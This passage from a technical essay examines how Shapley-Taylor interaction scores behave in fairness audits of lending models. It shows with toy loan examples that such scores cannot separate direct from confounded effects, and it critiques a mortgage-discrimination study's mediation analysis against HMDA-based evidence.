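Here n is the number of people in the subgroup and λ sets the strength of the pull. They group people by several protected traits at once and use the formula to adjust a score for how little an explanation changes when the inputs change slightly. They do not adjust interaction components.

An auditor could use the same formula for components. Suppose a subgroup of 25 people has an average pair component of 0.12, the overall average is 0.02, and λ is 50. The adjusted estimate is 0.053, less than half of the original. This is an improvement if the 0.12 came from a few odd files, but if the model does treat the subgroup differently, the adjustment hides most of the difference. The effect is strongest for the smallest minorities. In the standard statistical model, the right λ is the variance between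 people within a subgroup divided by the variance between subgroups, so the auditor can estimate it instead of choosing it. Printing the raw estimate and its interval next to the adjusted one lets readers see how much the adjustment matters.

### What a repeated audit would have to include

An auditor could test whether an interaction is stable enough to interpret by calculating its component for the deployed model under both value functions, using several random background samples from each reference group. Results for different reference groups should go in separate rows, because a change of sign between them is a property of the index, not noise. If the marginal component keeps its sign and approximate size across samples from the same group, a statement about this model is well supported. The auditor should also report how many real people have the input combinations on which the component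 depends.

A claim about the world also requires results from models retrained on resampled data, with their range reported separately. An outside auditor cannot get these through queries and would need the lender's training data or cooperation. Twenty retrained models are a reasonable start, but even if all 20 give the same sign, the true share that would give a different sign could be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 5% takes 59 models that all give the same sign.

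None of the studies above has done all this for Shapley-Taylor components. Gao and Sun come closest, and their insurance example suggests that some strong interactions would remain and others would disappear. An interaction that disappears on retraining may still harm the applicants scored by the deployed model, but it is poor evidence of a causal channel.

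## Whether scores can separate direct from indirect routes

Raskutti and colleagues warn that a finding about an input's importance may be stable and yet concern a different kind of relevance from the one being investigated. In an audit of subgroup differences, the most likely confusion is between direct and indirect routes. In the loan example, with group 0 as the background sample, the average components are 0.08 for group membership, 0.08 for debts and 0.06 for the pair. These are a direct effect, an indirect effect and an interaction between the two under one causal graph, but they mean something else under another graph that fits the same data equally well.

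### Two graphs for the same loan files

In the mediation graph, group membership affects debts, both affect default, and there are no common causes. The apparent causal reading of the three components is then correct, and group membership causes the whole gap of 0.22.

Now suppose that membership has no effect on debts, and that both depend on where a person grew up. Half of the applicants come from the north, where 90% of people belong to group 1 and 65% have high debts. The other half come from the south, where the figures are 10% and 15%. Within each region, high debts are equally common in both groups. The overall shares with high debts are nevertheless

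group 1: 0.9 × 0.65 + 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.60

group 0: 0.1 × 0.65 + 0.9 × 0.15 = 0.20

These shares are the same as in the original example. If region affects default only through debts, a lender whose files omit region would see the same data under this common-cause graph as under the mediation graph, and would train the same model.

The effects differ, though. Under the common-cause graph, moving a person from group 0 to group 1 would leave their debts unchanged, so there is no indirect effect. The move would raise risk by 0.05 for someone without high debts and by 0.20 for someone with them. If the groups are equally large, 40% of applicants have high debts, and the average effect is 0.05 + 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.11. The other 0.11 of the gap comes from confounding.

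The truth could also lie in between, with membership causing half of the difference in debts and region the other half:

| Share of the debt difference caused by membership | Direct | Indirect | Mediated interaction | Confounded | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0 | 0.22 |
| Half | 0.095 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.055 | 0.22 |
| None | 0.11 | 0 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.22 |

The Shapley-Taylor components are 0.08, 0.08 and 0.06 in every row.

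The components would not look odd to an auditor under the wrong graph, because each of them also has a causal reading under the common-cause graph. Under that graph, joining group 1 would raise the average risk of group 0's members by 0.08. If everybody belonged to group 0, the people now in group 1 would still have an average risk 0.08 higher than the rest, because more of them grew up in the north. Membership of group 1 adds 0.14 to the average risk of that group's members, 0.06 more than it would add for the others.

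### Why the calculation cannot choose

Calculating the components requires the model, the feature values of the people whose predictions are being explained, and a background sample. These inputs are identical under the two graphs, so the components are too. The graphs differ only in what would happen if somebody changed a person's group, and none of the inputs contains that information. The indirect effect is 0.08 under one graph and zero under the other, so no number calculated from these inputs can equal the indirect effect under both.

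This argument does not depend on the Shapley formula, so it applies to both value functions, every order k, Faith-Shap and averages over retrained models. It also applies to Shapley regressions, which add outcomes to the calculation, because the joint distribution of group, debts and default is the same under both graphs. More applicants would not help distinguish the graphs either, unless their files contained new kinds of information.

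The conditional value function lets debts vary with group membership, but it does not always recover the total effect. When only membership is known, the conditional average is 0.22 higher for group 1 than for group 0. That equals the total effect under the mediation graph but is twice the total effect under the common-cause graph. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) explains more generally that conditional scores can follow a variable's effects on others, as an intervention would, but they also follow associations from effects back to causes and cannot block a back-door path, a route that links two variables through a common cause. In its example, conditional scores were closer than marginal ones to scores based on the known graph, but still differed significantly from them.

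Heskes and colleagues discuss another approach, asymmetric Shapley values, which average only over orders in which causes become known before their effects. If the auditor places membership before debts and uses the conditional value function, membership receives the whole 0.22. This is correct under the mediation graph, but it follows from the order the auditor chose. The conditional version also cannot distinguish two inputs that affect each other from two inputs with a common cause.

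Asymmetric values are also fragile. Heskes and colleagues consider a model that outputs 1 when exactly one of two independent yes-or-no inputs is 1. For an output of 1, each input has a Shapley value of 1/4. If the user declares that one input precedes the other, the asymmetric values become 0 for the earlier input and 1/2 for the later one, even if the causal link between them has zero strength.

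The causal value function of Heskes and colleagues does distinguish the two graphs, but only because the user states which graph is correct. With only membership set, it gives a difference between the groups of 0.22 under the mediation graph and 0.11 under the common-cause graph.

### What breaks the tie

To choose the mediation graph over the common-cause graph, an auditor has to assume that no unrecorded factor influences both group membership and debts. Timing alone does not establish this. If people are born into their group, their later debts cannot have caused their membership, but their parents' circumstances may have influenced both.

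In the example, adding a column for region to the lender's files would be enough to tell the two explanations apart. Under the common-cause graph, 65% of northerners and 15% of southerners have high debts, regardless of group. If membership caused the whole difference and region were irrelevant, the figures within each region would still be 60% for group 1 and 20% for group 0. Real files seldom lack just one variable, so a difference that remains within regions could still have another common cause.

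Reading the components as direct and indirect effects on default also requires the other three assumptions of mediation analysis. In addition, the model's predictions must be accurate, and each level of debt must occur in both groups.

An auditor who wants to explain only the output of a lender's software can find the direct effect of group membership by querying the system alone. How far membership caused the differences in the inputs remains in dispute.

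Some decisions do not depend on which graph is correct. The reduction of 0.14 from giving group 1 the debts of group 0 is the same under either graph, so a government considering debt relief needs to know the effect of debts but not their origin. Their origin matters for other remedies. If group 1 has more debts because employers pay its members less, equal pay should narrow the gap in debts, but it would do little if the debts come from growing up in the north.

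### A split of the mortgage denial gap

Rajamanickam (2026), in *Decomposing Discrimination*, claims to have separated the two routes in real lending data. The study covers 89,465 applications for conventional home-purchase mortgages in New York State in 2022, of which 6,744 came from Black applicants and the rest from white applicants. Lenders denied 17.0% of the Black applicants and 9.5% of the white ones, a gap of 7.5 percentage points. The causal analysis uses a random subsample of 30,000 applications and starts from a total effect of 7.9 points:

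| Part | Percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 1.9 | 0.1 to 3.6 |
| Indirect, through finances | 6.1 | 4.1 to 8.0 |

Rajamanickam divides the indirect part among the debt-to-income ratio (2.4 points), credit score (1.6), income (1.4) and the loan-to-value ratio (0.7). SHAP, by comparison, attributes only 0.8 points to race. Rajamanickam concludes that most of the gap comes from structural inequality that SHAP cannot detect, and that 1.9 points is a conservative lower bound on direct discrimination.

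The effects in question are interventional, like the "randomized analog" in the dementia study: the analysis draws finances at random from those of white applicants in similar neighbourhoods. The direct part is then

direct = average over white applicants' finances of { denial rate of Black applicants with those finances − denial rate of white applicants with the same finances }

Rajamanickam accepts that unrecorded influences, such as inherited wealth and wage discrimination, affect both applicants' finances and lenders' decisions, but the paper's central claim is that the formula works despite them.

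### The missing step in the proof

The formula works only if the denial rate among Black applicants with a high debt ratio equals the rate that would result if all Black applicants were given a high debt ratio. Nguyen, Schmid and colleagues (2022), in *Clarifying causal mediation analysis*, explain that establishing this takes two steps, first from the whole population to people with a given exposure, here race, and then to those among them who also have a given value of the mediator, here the debt ratio. The second step requires that the mediator and the outcome have no unrecorded common cause. Rajamanickam takes both steps in one line of the proof but justifies only the first.

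A small example shows that the gap in the proof matters. Imagine a lender that looks only at savings. It denies 5% of applicants with large savings and 26% of the others, and ignores race and debt ratios. Half of the applicants in each racial group have large savings. These people take out larger loans, so more of them have high debt ratios: 50% against 10% among white applicants, and 90% against 50% among Black applicants. A researcher whose data omit savings would see these denial rates:

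| | High debt ratio | Low debt ratio | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| White applicants | 8.5% | 18.5% | 15.5% |
| Black applicants | 12.5% | 22.5% | 15.5% |

At either debt ratio, the lender denies Black applicants 4 percentage points more often than white applicants, because a high ratio is a stronger sign of large savings among white applicants. Among applicants with a high ratio, 83% of white applicants have large savings, compared with 64% of Black applicants. Rajamanickam's formula gives a direct effect of +4 points and an indirect effect of −4 points, although both are zero. This example satisfies every assumption the paper states for its identification result.

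The error can also go the other way. If people with large savings had lower debt ratios instead of higher ones, the formula would give −4 and +4, and could hide real discrimination of that size. So 1.9 points is not an established direct effect or a safe lower bound. The paper's separate argument for the bound is also incomplete, because it compares outcomes with race set to Black but leaves out the outcomes with race set to white, which the definition subtracts.

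Rajamanickam credits the weaker assumptions to *Causal mediation analysis for stochastic interventions* (Díaz and Hejazi, 2019). But that paper drops a different assumption, about how a person's outcome under one exposure relates to their mediator under another. *Nonparametric causal mediation analysis for stochastic interventional (in)direct effects* (2020), which extends its approach, explicitly assumes no unmeasured confounder of the mediator and the outcome.

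The mortgage study's sensitivity analysis considers common causes of race and denial, so it does not address common causes of finances and denial. Even for race and denial, it is not very reassuring, because an unrecorded variable associated with each by a risk ratio of 1.68 could account for the whole direct estimate. By the same formula, a ratio of about 1.1 could account for the lower end of the interval.

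### Credit scores that the public data do not contain

The mortgage study uses public data that lenders report under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act (HMDA). The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US agency that publishes the data, removes some items to protect applicants' privacy. According to the CFPB's *Disclosure of Loan-Level HMDA Data* (2018), these include credit scores and the results from automated underwriting software, which assesses applications. The CFPB publishes debt-to-income ratios between 36% and 50% in full, but others only as ranges.

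Rajamanickam therefore estimates credit scores, using the interest rate for approved loans and the lender's stated reason for rejected ones. Both come from the lender, so the lender's decision helps determine the estimated score, which the analysis treats as a cause of that decision. If lenders charged Black borrowers higher rates than white borrowers with the same true score, the estimated scores of Black borrowers would be too low, and the analysis could count some of the unequal treatment as an indirect effect of credit. Rajamanickam describes the problem as classical measurement error, which would probably make the indirect part look too small. But classical error is unrelated to the outcome, whereas the error in these estimates is related to the lender's decision.

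Rajamanickam also has to decide whether a neighbourhood's income level and minority share come before race in the causal order, a question like the one about region in the loan example. The study treats them as coming before race, but if race affects where people live, they are mediators. Rajamanickam acknowledges that reclassifying them would increase the indirect part and reduce the direct one.

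### What the 0.8 points describe

Rajamanickam got the SHAP figure by training a new classifier to predict denials from race, finances and neighbourhood. The 0.8 points measure how much that classifier relies on race. Nobody queried the lenders' own systems, which may not use race at all.

Rajamanickam explains the low figure by saying that SHAP attributes the indirect effect to the financial inputs. This can explain why 0.8 is below the total of 7.9, but not why it is below the direct estimate of 1.9, which also holds finances fixed. The difference may come from the models, since the causal estimate uses logistic regressions and the SHAP figure comes from boosted trees. The background sample and the method of averaging could also contribute.

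A Shapley-Taylor audit of the fitted regression could come close to the direct estimate. With white applicants as the background sample, the average single component for race is the change in predicted denials when their recorded race changes and their finances stay the same. This matches the formula for the direct part, apart from a statistical correction and the weighting of neighbourhoods. But calling the result an effect of race on lenders' decisions requires the assumption that the mortgage study fails to justify.

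### What would settle the question for a real lender

Better records narrow the range of answers. Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2024), in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, used the confidential version of the HMDA data, which includes credit scores and the recommendations of underwriting software. Their sample has nearly 9 million US applications from 2018 and 2019. The difference in denial rates between Black and white applicants was about 9 percentage points. It fell to 4.3 points when they adjusted for the software's recommendation, and to 2 points when they also adjusted for credit score, debts, loan size, lender and other factors.

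Bhutta and colleagues then checked what such a remainder means. The government-backed underwriting programs may not use race or proxies such as postcode, so race has no direct effect on their recommendations. Yet after adjustment for the recorded risk factors, the software was still 1.5 points less likely to recommend Black applicants for approval. They attribute this gap to risk factors that the software uses but the HMDA data omit, such as cash reserves. Since a regression with real credit scores leaves 1.5 points where the direct effect is known to be zero, a remainder of 1.9 points in less detailed data is weak evidence of direct discrimination.

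Among the 100 largest lenders, the unexplained gaps were close to zero at lenders with the least strict standards and larger at stricter ones. This also suggests that part of the 2 points reflects unrecorded risk. Bhutta and colleagues conclude that the unexplained gap overstates unequal treatment by lenders, though they found signs of poorer service to minority borrowers.

For a particular lender, an investigator would need the complete files from before each decision, including true credit scores, reserves and the software's recommendation. If software makes the decision, the investigator should also query the deployed system. Díaz and Hejazi point out that an experiment can always identify direct effects if it randomises both the exposure and the mediator. An auditor can do this in test files by varying the financial entries and the signals of race independently.

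To test human underwriters, the lender could hide names and other signs of race from them in a random half of real applications. The difference in the denial gap between the two halves would measure the effect of seeing those signs. This experiment would miss unequal help before an application is complete, which may matter because lenders often attributed the unexplained denials to missing documents or failed verification. Researchers could test that stage by sending enquiries that are identical except for randomly assigned names.

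None of these experiments would show why the applicants' finances differ. To find out, the investigator would need records of family wealth, region and schooling from before the applicants took on debt, and would still have to defend a causal graph. Randomly assigned debt relief could establish how much debt affects default in each group, but not how much of the difference in debt between groups is caused by group membership.
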